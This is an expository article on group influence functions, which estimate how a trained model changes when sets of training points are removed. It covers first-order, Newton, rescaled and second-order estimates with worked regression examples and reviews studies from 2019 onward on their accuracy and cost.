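# Group influence functions: estimating the effect of removing sets of training points

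## Before 2019: estimating a removal without retraining

Group influence functions are formulas that estimate how a trained model would change if a whole set of its training points had been absent, without training the model again. They belong to data attribution, the study of how a model's behaviour depends on its training data. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s and early 1980s to find observations that distorted a fitted model, usually one observation at a time and in small tables. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) later tested large groups systematically in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. They found that the estimates ranked groups of real data by effect in nearly the right order but understated the size of the effects. Basu, You and Feizi (2020) added a second-order correction in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*.

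Training data often comes in groups, such as the records of one hospital, the output of one laboratory run, or the examples that one crowdworker wrote for pay. Koh and colleagues give several reasons to study a group's effect on a model. A researcher may suspect that an experimental batch has skewed the model, or want to know what a demographic group contributes to it. A company may want to divide credit among crowdworkers. Studying a single record seldom answers these questions, and a group can matter a great deal even when none of its members does. If ten near-copies of a record all affect the model in the same way, deleting one may change little because the other nine remain.

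The direct way to measure the effect of removing a group is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the results. This takes one training run per group, and n points form 2ⁿ possible groups. Even a short list of groups takes a lot of compute. Koh and colleagues retrained logistic regression, a small and fast classifier, without each of 1,700 groups per dataset. They left their largest dataset, with 392,702 examples, out of that comparison because retraining on it so many times would have taken too much compute.

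Some definitions make the comparison exact. Each training point i has a loss ℓᵢ(θ), which measures how badly a model with parameters θ fits that point. Training picks the trained parameters θ̂ that minimise the sum of these losses, usually with an added penalty on large parameters. The target f(θ) is the quantity whose change is of interest, such as the model's prediction or its loss on one test point. The actual effect of a group is then

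actual effect = f(parameters retrained without the group) − f(θ̂).

A negative actual effect means that the target falls when the group goes.

### First-order influence

Reducing a group's weight slightly, instead of removing the group entirely, makes it possible to estimate the effect of removal without retraining. Jaeckel (1972), in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a Bell Laboratories memorandum, started from the jackknife, which estimates the variance and bias of a statistic by recomputing it with each observation omitted in turn. Omitting an observation means giving it a weight of zero. Jaeckel instead gave it slightly less weight than the others and took the limit as the difference approached zero, which replaces the recomputation with a derivative.

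For a group, the same idea runs as follows. Every point in the group gets the weight 1 − t, and every other point keeps the weight 1. Let θ(t) be the parameters that minimise the reweighted loss. At t = 0 they are the trained parameters θ̂, and at t = 1 they are the parameters retrained without the group. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every t

(gradient of the full training loss at θ(t)) − t · (summed gradient of the group's losses at θ(t)) = 0.

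Differentiating this equation with respect to t gives

(H − tK) θ′(t) − g = 0.

Here g is the summed gradient of the group's losses. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the full training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves, and K is the part of H that comes from the group. Setting t = 0 removes K from the equation and leaves θ′(0) = H⁻¹g, with everything evaluated at θ̂. This is the speed at which the parameters start to move when the group begins to lose weight. Extrapolating that speed in a straight line to t = 1 predicts a total change of H⁻¹g in the parameters. The chain rule converts it into a change in the target:

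first-order influence = ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ g.

Read from right to left, the formula multiplies the group's gradient by the inverse Hessian, which accounts for the curvature of the training loss, and then by the target's sensitivity to the parameters. It requires a twice-differentiable loss and an invertible Hessian. The Hessian is invertible when the training loss curves upward in every direction. *Under the Influence*, a controlled evaluation from November 2026, still starts its derivation from the same question about leaving out one point. Signs and constants vary between papers because some authors define influence as the effect of adding weight, which reverses the sign, and average the loss over the n points instead of summing it.

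First-order influence is additive, so the estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members. This is because the vector g is a sum over the group's members, while ∇f(θ̂) and H⁻¹ are the same for every group. Once each training point has a score, estimating the effect of removing any group only requires adding its members' scores. Koh and colleagues point out that this doesn't work when the target is the loss on the removed points themselves, because the target then changes with the group and each group needs its own calculation.

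### Two examples

Example (a) is a mean, a model with one parameter. Fitting θ by least squares to 60 zeros and 40 ones gives θ = 0.4. Without the ones, θ is 0, so the actual effect of removing them is −0.4. With the loss ½(y − θ)², the gradient at each 1 is −(1 − 0.4) = −0.6, and the 40 gradients sum to −24. Each of the 100 points adds 1 to the Hessian, so the Hessian is 100. The first-order influence is −24/100 = −0.24.

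The whole shortfall arises because first-order influence extends the initial rate of change in a straight line. As the ones lose weight, the mean actually follows the curve 40(1 − t)/(100 − 40t). It falls at a rate of 0.24 at the start and 0.67 at the end, because each equal reduction in weight is a larger share of the total weight that remains.

Example (b) is a line through the origin, y = θx. Ninety points have x = 1 and y = 0, and ten have x = 3 and y = 3. The least-squares slope is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x², or 90/180 = 0.5. Without the ten high points the slope is 0, so the actual effect of removing them is −0.5. The gradient of each high point is −3 × (3 − 1.5) = −4.5, and the ten sum to −45. The Hessian is the sum of x², or 180. First-order influence is therefore −45/180 = −0.25, which is half the actual effect.

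The estimate is much more accurate for a different group of ten in the same data. Removing ten of the ninety low points raises the slope from 0.5 to 90/170, an increase of 0.029, and first-order influence predicts an increase of 0.028. Both groups make up a tenth of the data, so the difference in accuracy is not due to group size.

The same groups show why no additive estimate can be right for every group. Removing the ten high points and ten low points together changes the slope by −0.5, exactly as much as removing the high points alone, but the actual effects of removing each group separately add up to −0.47.

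### Leverage and the Newton estimate

The two groups of ten differ in leverage. A point's leverage is the share of the total curvature in its own direction that the point contributes. In example (b), a high point has leverage 9/180 = 0.05 and a low point has leverage 1/180. With several features, the leverage of a point with feature vector x is h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x, where the rows of X are the feature vectors of all the training points.

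Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, used leverage to compute the exact effect of deleting one observation from a single fit. For least squares, the change in the parameters is the first-order change divided by 1 − h, where h is the observation's leverage. Deleting one high point in example (b) changes the slope by −0.025/0.95 = −0.0263, so first-order influence underestimates the size of the change by only 5 per cent. Deleting all ten high points changes the slope nineteen times as much as deleting one.

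Cook wanted a way to find critical observations, and tried the measure on a table of employment and six economic variables from 1947 to 1962. Deleting 1951 would have moved the fitted parameters furthest, although 1956 had the largest residual relative to its expected spread and 1962 had the highest leverage. An observation needs some of both to have a large effect on the fit. Cook and Weisberg (1980) were already discussing the influence of "individual or groups of cases" in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*.

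For a group, the counterpart of Cook's correction is the one-step Newton estimate. At the trained parameters the gradient of the full loss is zero, so the remaining data has the gradient −g, and its Hessian is H − K. Newton's method replaces the remaining loss with a quadratic that has the same slope and curvature at θ̂, and moves to the bottom of that quadratic. The predicted change in the parameters is

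(H − K)⁻¹ g.

The Newton estimate differs from first-order influence only in leaving the group's own curvature out of the Hessian. In example (b), removing the high points reduces the Hessian by 90, and the Newton estimate is −45/90 = −0.5. In example (a), it is −24/60 = −0.4. Both match the actual effect exactly because squared loss is quadratic in the parameters, so the minimum of Newton's quadratic approximation is the retrained minimum.

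With one parameter and squared loss, first-order influence equals the actual effect multiplied by one minus the group's share of the curvature. The ones in example (a) account for 40 per cent of the curvature, so the estimate is 60 per cent of the actual effect. The high points in example (b) account for half, so the estimate is half the actual effect. With many parameters, a group can account for most of the curvature in one direction and almost none in another, so no single factor relates the estimate to the actual effect.

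The exactness applies to the parameters and to any target that is linear in them, such as a prediction. For a curved target, a straight-line estimate adds error even when the parameters are exact. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, a paper from February 2026, works this out for the squared error on the deleted point itself. If that point has residual e and leverage h, the first-order estimate of the rise in its error is 2e²h. A Newton step followed by a straight-line estimate of the target gives 2e²h/(1 − h), and the exact rise exceeds this by e²h²/(1 − h)². For one high point in example (b), the first-order estimate is 0.225, the Newton estimate is 0.237 and the exact rise is 0.243. Evaluating the target at the new parameters, instead of extrapolating it, gives the exact rise.

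Pregibon (1981), in *Logistic Regression Diagnostics*, brought one-step estimates to logistic regression, where the loss is not quadratic and no exact shortcut exists. A well-designed program could compute the diagnostics from by-products of the ordinary fit, and SAS's *The LOGISTIC Procedure* still lists them as an option. Pregibon found the Newton step remarkably accurate for deleting one observation. However, the curvature in logistic regression changes as the parameters move, and Breheny warns in lecture notes on advanced regression that the approximation may be far off when one point has a very large influence.

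The Newton estimate did not replace first-order influence because it requires more computation. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, note that first-order influence can reuse one inverse Hessian for every group, whereas the Newton estimate needs an updated inverse for each, so people rarely use it at scale. The Newton estimate is also not additive, so summing stored scores for individual points does not give the estimate for a group.

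### Into machine learning

Jaeckel's derivative and the influence curve of Hampel (1974), which treats an estimator's first derivative as a guide to its robustness, remained mostly tools of statistics for four decades. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used them to explain a machine-learning model's predictions. The main obstacle was the Hessian, H. With n training points and p parameters, forming and inverting it takes on the order of np² + p³ operations, which is infeasible for millions of parameters. Koh and Liang avoided forming H by using an iterative method to approximate the product of H⁻¹ and the target's gradient, once per test point. They then took the dot product of the result with each training point's gradient.

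In their tests, they removed one point at a time. For logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, they retrained without each of the 500 points with the largest estimated influence, and the estimates closely matched the actual changes in test loss. For a small neural network that had not finished converging, they had to add a constant to the diagonal of the Hessian to make the calculation stable. Across 100 removals, the estimated and actual changes for this network had a Pearson correlation of 0.86.

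In one case study, Koh and Liang came close to studying the influence of a group. They removed most of the children from the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients, leaving four children, three of whom had returned to hospital soon after discharge. The resulting model misclassified many children in the test data. For one of those test children, each of the four training children had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient. Koh and Liang still scored each patient separately, and they listed the effect of a whole hospital's patients as an open problem, because influence functions depend on the model not changing too much.

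### Order and size

A correlation of 0.86 is evidence that the estimates rise and fall with the true effects, but not that they are the right size. Tests of group influence need to assess correlation and size separately.

Spearman correlation compares ranks. It equals 1 whenever the estimates put the groups in the same order as the actual effects, whatever the gaps between them. Pearson correlation compares the values and equals 1 when all the pairs lie on one rising straight line, but that line may have any slope and start anywhere. Raw R² judges size. It compares each estimate with the actual effect directly, without first fitting a line between them:

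raw R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the actual effects from their mean).

It equals 1 only if every estimate is correct, and it is negative if the estimates do worse than assigning every group the average actual effect.

Suppose that five groups have actual effects of −0.1, −0.2, −0.3, −0.4 and −0.5, and that an estimator always returns half the actual effect. The estimates rank the groups correctly and lie on a straight line when plotted against the actual effects, so both correlations are 1. The squared errors add up to 0.1375 and the squared deviations from the mean to 0.1, so raw R² is −0.375. Someone could rely on this estimator to choose which of five data sources to inspect first, but if they used it to decide whether the model could do without a source, they would underestimate that source's effect by half.

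## 2019: groups ranked well, effects underestimated, and why

Koh and colleagues tried to make first-order influence estimates as inaccurate as possible. They removed up to a quarter of the training data at a time and chose groups whose members resembled one another and so were likely to push the model in the same direction.

### The constructed groups

Each model was a logistic regression with a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² on its parameters θ, with λ chosen by cross-validation. Four of the five datasets came from Koh and Liang's earlier tests on single points: hospital readmissions of diabetic patients (20,000 training examples), spam email (4,137), photographs of dogs and fish (1,800) and handwritten digits (55,000). The fifth, CDR, has 24,177 examples, each a sentence that mentions a chemical and a disease, and the model predicts whether the chemical causes the disease.

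Koh and colleagues built groups in seven ways. Some groups had similar values of one feature, some came from a single cluster when the points were clustered by features or by loss gradients, and some were random draws from one class or from the whole dataset. The last two methods selected points with large positive or large negative influence on the loss of a chosen test point. The first five methods produced 100 groups each, with sizes spaced evenly from 0.25 to 25 per cent of the data. The two influence-based methods each produced 100 groups for each of six test points, for a total of 1,700 groups across all seven methods. The digit dataset had slightly fewer groups because no single digit makes up a quarter of the images.

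"On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects" compares the estimated effect of removing each group with the actual effect of retraining without it. It measures the effect on the linear prediction θᵀx for one test point, the loss on one test point, and the self-loss, which is the total loss on the removed points. Across datasets and these three measures, the Spearman correlation between estimated and actual effects ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. The estimates usually had the right sign but were too small. A stronger regularisation penalty generally raised the correlation. The paper shows the errors in size as scatter plots but gives no summary number for them, such as raw R².

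Group sizes varied a hundredfold, which may have made the ranking easier, since a large group tends to have both a large estimated effect and a large actual effect. Koh and colleagues partly guarded against this in the influence-based groups by drawing some small groups only from the most influential points and others from a much wider pool, so that small groups could have either high or low average influence.

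### Groups that already existed

Two case studies used groups that the researchers had not constructed. The labels in CDR came from 28 labelling functions, short programs that either assign a label to a sentence or abstain. Each of Koh and colleagues' groups consisted of the examples that one function had labelled. The estimated and actual effects on total test loss had a Spearman correlation of 1.

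A labelling function's influence increased with the number of examples it labelled, but not with its accuracy. This is partly because each function gives only positive or only negative labels, so removing one that labelled many examples shifts the balance between the classes. That shift helps the model on one class and hurts it on the other.

The second case was MultiNLI, the large dataset missing from the main comparison. The model judges whether one sentence agrees with another, contradicts it or does neither. The training examples came from 380 crowdworkers, and each worker's examples formed a group. The Spearman correlation ranged from 0.77 to 0.86 across genres of text, lower than for any of the constructed groups. The model's test accuracy was only 50.4 per cent on three classes.

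The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict the worker's influence. The most prolific worker wrote 35,000 examples and had a negative influence on test performance. Koh and colleagues retrained the model without those examples and reported that the result confirmed the estimate, but it is hard to tell from their account whether removing the examples helped or hurt. They write in the main text that overall performance got worse without the worker, and in the appendix that the worker's examples lowered performance on many genres.

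### The exception: groups whose removal lowers test loss

Underestimation had one exception. When the target was test loss and the group had negative influence, meaning that its removal should lower the loss, the estimate was often too large instead of too small. Koh and colleagues traced this to the curvature of the target. If removing a group changes the parameters by Δ, then the change in the target is approximately

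∇f(θ̂)ᵀΔ + ½ Δᵀ∇²f(θ̂)Δ.

First-order influence leaves out the second term, which is never negative for a convex loss. Omitting it makes a predicted rise in loss too small. It also makes a predicted fall larger, which can outweigh the usual underestimation of Δ.

Example (b) shows both cases. Removing the ten high points moves the slope θ from 0.5 to 0, while first-order influence predicts a move to 0.25. The squared loss on a test point with x = 1 is ½(y − θ)². If y = 1, the loss rises by 0.375 and the estimated rise is 0.125, a third of the actual effect. If y = 0.2, the loss falls by 0.025 and the estimated fall is 0.075, three times the actual effect.

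The exception affects the estimated size of effects more than the ranking of groups. In binary logistic regression, the loss on a test point either always rises or always falls as the prediction increases, so the estimates rank groups equally well for the loss and the prediction. Koh and colleagues could also reduce the error by first estimating the new parameters and then computing the loss there. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) instead adds the missing curvature term to first-order influence.

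### Where the shortfall comes from

To explain the underestimation, Koh and colleagues used the one-step Newton estimate to split the error in two:

actual effect − first-order influence = (actual effect − Newton estimate) + (Newton estimate − first-order influence).

The first part depends only on how the curvature changes as the parameters move, so it is zero for squared loss, whose curvature is constant. It was also small in most of the paper's logistic regressions, with larger errors on the diabetes data. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the second part, which comes from leaving the group's curvature in the Hessian.

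For a linear prediction, the second part has a simple form. Choose coordinates in which the total curvature is 1 in every direction, and line up the axes so that the group's curvature splits into separate shares, one per axis. Let sⱼ be the group's share along axis j, and let aⱼ and bⱼ be the components of the target's gradient and the group's gradient. Then

first-order influence = Σ aⱼbⱼ

Newton estimate = Σ aⱼbⱼ / (1 − sⱼ).

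Every term in the Newton estimate is at least as large in magnitude as the matching first-order influence term. The difference is greatest along axes where the group supplies most of the curvature. The penalty also supplies some curvature, so the group's share sⱼ never reaches 1. If σ is the largest curvature of the unpenalised loss, the factor 1/(1 − sⱼ) can't exceed 1 + σ/λ. This limit was very loose in the experiments because λ was small compared with σ.

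If the group consists of m copies of one point, only one axis matters. With h as the leverage of a single copy, the formula becomes

Newton estimate = first-order influence / (1 − mh).

The ten high points in example (b) each have leverage 0.05, so dividing by 1 − 0.5 changes the estimate from −0.25 to −0.5. For copies of one point, first-order influence always has the same sign as the Newton estimate and is never larger in magnitude. Self-loss behaves similarly because the group's gradient is also the target's gradient, so each product aⱼbⱼ is a square and no terms cancel. Influence must therefore underestimate the change in self-loss, apart from errors due to higher derivatives. This also explains a downward bias that earlier researchers saw when they used influence to approximate leave-one-out cross-validation.

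With a mixed group and an ordinary test point, the terms can have opposite signs, and the first-order estimate can then have the wrong sign. Suppose one axis contributes 3 to first-order influence and has a share of 0.25, while another contributes −2 and has a share of 0.6. First-order influence is 1, but the Newton estimate is 3/0.75 − 2/0.4 = 4 − 5 = −1.

Koh and colleagues built a dataset in which this happens. They drew 120 points with 60 features and looked for the pairs of points whose predicted parameter changes differed most in direction between the two methods. They then solved for a test point that made the two sets of estimates nearly uncorrelated. For some pairs, the two estimates had opposite signs.

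In their other counterexample, each removed group consisted of copies of a single point, so the estimates had the right signs, but they still ranked the groups incorrectly. The points lay on two axes, at a different distance from the origin on each, which made the factors much larger for groups on one axis. One group could therefore have a smaller first-order estimate than another but a larger Newton estimate.

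These counterexamples had to be constructed deliberately, and the theory allowed a much less regular relationship between predicted and actual effects than the real datasets showed. Koh and colleagues left open why the relationship was so regular in real data, and whether it would also be regular for neural networks. The NeurIPS meta-review of their paper had also asked for a discussion of non-convex models. Variation within a group does seem to matter in practice. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) found that first-order errors tended to be larger when the members' influences varied more, although they measured the errors against a substitute for retraining.

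### Rescaling each point by its leverage

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, proposed an answer to the open question. Their rescaled influence function is still additive, but it sums the Newton estimates for removing each point alone. In linear regression, this multiplies each point's first-order influence by Cook's correction, 1/(1 − h), where h is the point's leverage. The same factor works for logistic regression with h = p(1 − p)xᵀH⁻¹x, where p is the model's predicted probability for that point.

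The factor 1/(1 − h) is always greater than 1, which explains why first-order influence underestimates a group's effect when the members' influences have the same sign. If the factor is similar for most points, the estimate is too small by about the same proportion for every group, so the groups are still ranked correctly. If the factor varies a lot between points, the ranking can be wrong.

To test this, Rubinstein and Hopkins trained logistic regressions on five two-class tasks. Two used the spam and dog-and-fish datasets from 2019, and the others involved distinguishing cats from dogs, cars from trucks, and natural from artificial sounds. They removed between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the training points, using random groups, clusters and groups of highly influential points. The rescaled estimates were nearly always close to the actual effects, while first-order influence usually underestimated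 them. The rescaled estimates also had visible errors, most clearly on the sound dataset.

First-order influence failed to rank the groups correctly in the Cat vs Dog dataset, which has 9,600 images and 2,048 features. The relation between estimated and actual effects depended on how the researchers selected the group, so a group with a larger estimate could have a smaller actual effect than a group selected another way. The rescaled estimates remained accurate. The ranking failure is direct evidence that the good rankings found in 2019 do not extend to all real data, even for logistic regression.

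The number of points per feature made a large difference. On film reviews with 512 features, the two estimates were similar when there were many more reviews than features, but first-order influence became less accurate as the number of reviews fell. A strong penalty also made the two estimates more similar, because the removed points then accounted for less of the total curvature.

Leverage explains only part of the 2019 results. The leverages in a dataset of n points and d features add up to at most d, so their average is at most d/n. In the diabetes data this bound is 127/20,000, or 0.6 per cent. Rescaling would therefore raise a typical point's influence by less than 1 per cent, yet Koh and colleagues found underestimation on that dataset too. They also removed groups up to five times as large as the largest in the 2025 tests. With such groups, much of the shortfall can come from curvature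 that the members contribute together, which no calculation for one point at a time includes.

In example (b), the rescaled influence of each high point is −0.0263, which is the exact effect of deleting that point alone. The ten influences add up to −0.263, but deleting all ten points together has an effect of −0.5. The sum underestimates the effect because all ten points constrain the same parameter, and each point's leverage is calculated with the other nine still present.

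Rescaling is exact when the removed points do not overlap, even if they make up half of the data. Suppose every feature has its own pair of training points, both with x = 1, one with y = 0 and the other with y = 1. Each fitted slope is 0.5. Removing the y = 1 point from every pair takes each slope to 0, an actual effect of −0.5. First-order influence predicts −0.25. Each removed point has leverage 0.5, so rescaling doubles the estimate to −0.5, which matches the actual effect.

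Rubinstein and Hopkins's guarantee has the same limitation. They proved that the rescaled estimate is close to the Newton estimate if the gradients and curvatures of different points overlap little. For least squares with random Gaussian features, their informal calculation suggests that the relative error is small if far fewer than n/√d points are removed.

### How the errors grow with group size and dimension

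The 2019 theory could not explain why the Newton estimate was so accurate. Its bound assumed a minimum curvature for all possible parameters, which only the penalty can guarantee in logistic regression. The bound also grew with 1/λ³, where λ is the strength of the penalty. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) pointed out that typical penalties are so weak that such bounds can get worse as the dataset grows. Their new bound needs sufficient curvature only near the parameters that the Newton step reaches.

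They used it to work out how the errors scale in logistic regression with independent Gaussian features. Let k be the number of removed points, and assume that k and d are both much smaller than √n. For a random group, the average errors in the parameters have the following orders, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

distance from the Newton estimate to the retrained parameters: kd/n²

distance from the Newton estimate to the first-order estimate: (k + d)√(kd)/n².

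The second distance is larger than the first by a factor of order (k + d)/√(kd). With 100 features, this factor is about 10 for one removed point and 2 for 100 removed points. The Newton estimate is therefore much more accurate when there are many more features than removed points. For random groups, the same holds when there are many more removed points than features.

For the worst possible group of k points, however, the Newton estimate's error is of order (k² + kd)/n², and the Newton and first-order estimates differ by an amount of order (k² + d√(kd))/n². The Newton estimate still has a clear advantage if d is much larger than k. If k is much larger than d, both quantities are of order k²/n² and the advantage is no longer certain.

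Removing a random group changes the parameters by order √(kd)/n. Dividing the distance between the two estimates by this change gives first-order influence a relative shortfall of order (k + d)/n. The d/n term comes from the average leverage, which the rescaled influence function corrects for. The k/n term comes from the fraction of the data removed, because a random group supplies roughly that fraction of the curvature in every direction.

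Rubinstein and Hopkins correct for the k/n part by multiplying the rescaled estimate by n/(n − k), and call the result the doubly rescaled influence function. In tests that removed random groups from 65,536 synthetic points and from the film reviews, it was substantially more accurate than first-order influence or single rescaling, especially for larger groups. The extra factor is the same for all groups of one size, so it changes their estimated effects but not their order.

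The estimators give these results for the removals worked through so far:

| Estimator | Example (a): the 40 ones | Example (b): the ten high points | One point from each feature's pair |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First-order influence | −0.24 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Rescaled influence | −0.242 | −0.263 | −0.5 |
| Doubly rescaled influence | −0.404 | −0.292 | −1.0 |
| One-step Newton estimate | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
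| Actual effect | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The second factor nearly corrects the estimate in example (a), where every point has the same curvature. It helps little in example (b), where a tenth of the points supply half the curvature, and in the last column it doubles an estimate that was already exact.

None of the five datasets from the main 2019 experiment meets the conditions for the scaling laws. The diabetes data comes closest, with 127 features when √n is 141, while the spam data has 3,289 features when √n is 64. Rubinstein and Hopkins conjecture that the rates for random groups still hold when k and d are as large as a fixed fraction of n. For worst-case groups of that size, they expect the Newton error to have an extra term of order k²d√d/n³.

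## 2020: the second-order correction, its accuracy and its cost

First-order influence and its rescaled version both leave out the group's combined contribution to the curvature. In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi added the second-order term of the expansion to try to capture part of this contribution without inverting a new matrix for every group. They tested the result on groups of up to 60 per cent of the data.

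### Deriving the estimate

Let p be the fraction of the training points that belong to the group. Each member gets the weight 1 + ε, and every other point gets the weight 1 − εp/(1 − p), so the total weight stays fixed. At ε = 0 all the weights are 1. At ε = −1 the group's members have weight 0 and every other point has weight 1/(1 − p). Scaling all the remaining losses equally doesn't move the minimum of their sum, so if the objective has no separate penalty, ε = −1 gives the parameters from retraining without the group.

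At the minimum for any ε, the gradient of the reweighted loss is zero:

(1 − εp/(1 − p)) · (gradient of the full training loss) + (ε/(1 − p)) · (summed gradient of the group's losses) = 0.

Now write the minimising parameters as θ̂ + εθ₁ + ε²θ₂ + … and expand both gradients around θ̂. As before, g is the group's summed gradient at θ̂, H is the full Hessian and K is the group's part of it. The full gradient is zero at θ̂, so it becomes H(εθ₁ + ε²θ₂), and the group's gradient becomes g + εKθ₁. The equation holds for every small ε only if the coefficient of each power of ε is zero:

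from ε: Hθ₁ + g/(1 − p) = 0

from ε²: Hθ₂ − (p/(1 − p))Hθ₁ + (1/(1 − p))Kθ₁ = 0.

Solving these in turn gives

θ₁ = −H⁻¹g/(1 − p)

θ₂ = (p/(1 − p)) · (I − H⁻¹K/p) θ₁,

where I is the identity matrix.

The factor 1/(1 − p) in θ₁ comes from raising the other points' weights as the group's weights are reduced. The bracket in θ₂ compares the group's average curvature with that of all the data. If the two are equal, H⁻¹K/p is the identity and θ₂ is zero.

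The equation for ε² should also contain half the third derivative of the training loss, applied twice to θ₁. Basu, You and Feizi drop this term, assuming that third derivatives are small. These derivatives are zero for squared loss, and Basu et al. take their classification results as evidence that the assumption roughly holds for cross-entropy, the loss used in logistic regression. Giordano, Jordan and Broderick (2019), in *A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, keep the term in a similar expansion that can go to any order. The missing term is of the same order in ε as θ₂, so the 2020 estimate is a complete second-order expansion only when the third derivatives vanish.

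### The signs for removal

Removing the group means setting ε = −1. That reverses the sign of the first-order term but not of the second, because ε² = 1. The predicted change in the parameters is therefore −θ₁ + θ₂, or

((1 − 2p)/(1 − p)²) · H⁻¹g + (1/(1 − p)²) · H⁻¹KH⁻¹g.

Multiplying by the target's gradient gives the second-order group influence.

In their main theorem, Basu, You and Feizi instead define the estimate as θ₁ + θ₂, which corresponds to ε = +1, or doubling the group's weight. They use the removal signs later, in the formula for selecting groups. Reversing the sign of the theorem's whole sum would subtract the correction instead of adding it.

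In example (b), the high points are a tenth of the data but account for half the curvature, and their first-order influence is −0.25. Dividing this by 1 − p = 0.9 gives −0.278. The second term adds −0.123, for a total of −0.401 against an actual effect of −0.5. If the second term had the wrong sign, the total would be −0.154, which is further from the actual effect than first-order influence.

In example (a), the ones make up 40 per cent of both the data and the curvature, so the second term is zero. The factor 1/(1 − p) alone turns −0.24 into −0.4, the exact answer.

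The second term can also reduce the estimate. Ten of the low points in example (b) supply less than a proportional share of the curvature. The factor alone gives 0.0309, and the second term lowers this to 0.0293, compared with an actual effect of 0.0294.

### When two terms are enough

The axes from the analysis of the Newton estimate show when the correction works well. Suppose the group supplies a share s of the curvature along one axis, and let r = (s − p)/(1 − p). The Newton estimate multiplies first-order influence along that axis by

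1/(1 − s) = (1/(1 − p)) · (1 + r + r² + …).

Second-order influence keeps only 1 + r from the series, so it equals the Newton estimate multiplied by 1 − r². For the high points r is 0.44, so the estimate is 80 per cent of the Newton value.

The estimate's accuracy therefore depends on the gap between the group's share of the curvature, s, and its share of the data, p. If the two shares match, the estimate can be accurate even for a very large group. But if the group contains more than half the data, the coefficient 1 − 2p is negative, and the estimate has the wrong sign along any axis where s is less than 2p − 1. For a group with 60 per cent of the data, the sign is wrong along any axis where the group supplies less than 20 per cent of the curvature.

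### Tests on logistic regression and a small network

Basu, You and Feizi tested the estimate mainly on logistic regression, using MNIST's handwritten digits and a synthetic dataset of 10,000 points with five features and two classes. The groups were either random or coherent. On MNIST, each coherent group contained 100 to 3,500 images from one class. For each group size on MNIST, they removed 500 groups, retrained the model each time and repeated the experiment ten times. They computed the Pearson correlation between the estimated and actual effects, mostly for a test point that the model had misclassified.

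The second-order term made little difference for small random groups but helped more for large ones. When more than 36 per cent of MNIST was removed, the correlation was almost always at least 40 per cent higher than with first-order influence, and when half was removed, it was over 55 per cent higher. For coherent groups, the gain was at least 15 per cent at every size. On the small Iris dataset, with 200 random groups per size, the gains were also larger once more than a third of the data was removed.

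Within one group size, the factor 1/(1 − p) is the same for every group and can't change a Pearson correlation, so the improvement must come from the curvature term. This is easy to explain for coherent groups but more surprising for random ones, whose curvature should resemble that of the whole dataset. A likely reason on MNIST is that the model has thousands of parameters, so even a random half of the images can account for quite different shares of the curvature in different directions.

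There is less evidence on whether the estimates are the right size. In the synthetic data, the second-order estimates stayed fairly close to the actual effects even when 60 per cent of the points were removed, while the first-order estimates were far off. The paper shows this in scatter plots and gives no measure such as raw R².

The correction did not make the estimates reliable for neural networks. Basu, You and Feizi trained a network with two hidden layers and sigmoid activations on MNIST, added 0.01 to the diagonal of its Hessian, and removed random and coherent groups of 10 to 50 per cent of the data. The first-order and second-order estimates were both too small, and neither correlated significantly with the actual effects, although the second-order one did marginally better. Heo and colleagues later found the correction unstable across six pairs of datasets and models, and pointed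 out that a non-convex model's trained parameters need not change smoothly with ε.

### What the correction costs

In all these estimates, the most computation goes into solving linear systems, that is, finding H⁻¹v for some vector v. For large models, researchers usually do this with conjugate gradients, an iterative method that repeatedly multiplies the Hessian by a vector.

Basu, You and Feizi write in their main text that the second-order estimate needs only one more Hessian-vector product than the first-order one, but their appendix shows that it also needs a second full run of conjugate gradients. For MNIST groups of up to 20 per cent of the data, the average running time was 16.7 seconds for the first-order estimate and 28.2 seconds for the second-order one.

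The difference is much larger when comparing many groups. First-order influence needs only one solve per target, but the second-order term also contains H⁻¹g, which differs for every group. With one target and 1,700 groups, first-order influence takes one solve and second-order influence takes 1,701.

| Method | Work shared by all groups, for one target | Work for each group | Additive? |
|---|---|---|---|
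| Retraining | None | A training run | No |
| One-step Newton | None | A solve with a new Hessian | No |
| First-order | One solve | A sum of stored scores | Yes |
| Rescaled, for linear and logistic regression | One solve, plus one per training point for its leverage | A sum of stored scores | Yes |
| Second-order | One solve | A solve with the original Hessian and a product with the group's Hessian | No |

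The alternative is to compute H⁻¹ times each training point's gradient in advance and store the results. A group's H⁻¹g is the sum of its members' stored vectors, so each group then needs only that sum and one product with the group's Hessian. For logistic regression on 55,000 digits with 784 features and ten classes, this means storing about 430 million numbers.

The claim that the second-order correction adds little computation is reasonable for models small enough to factorise the Hessian. Giordano and colleagues factorise it once and reuse the result for every new set of weights, so each later solve is fast.

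For small models, however, there are also better alternatives. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) writes the exact effect of removing k points from a least-squares fit in terms of (I − M)⁻¹, where M is a k × k matrix containing the members' leverages and the overlaps between them. First-order influence replaces this inverse with I, and a second-order estimate replaces it with I + M. When k is small, computing the inverse takes little extra work and gives the exact answer. This second-order estimate leaves the other points' weights unchanged, so it gives −0.336 in example (a) and −0.375 in example (b), which are less accurate than the estimates that keep the total weight fixed.

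### Searching for the most influential group

A harder task than estimating the effect of removing a given group is finding the k points whose removal would change the target most in a chosen direction. Trying every group is rarely possible. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, calculate that checking every group of 10 among 100 points would take about 200 days at a microsecond per group.

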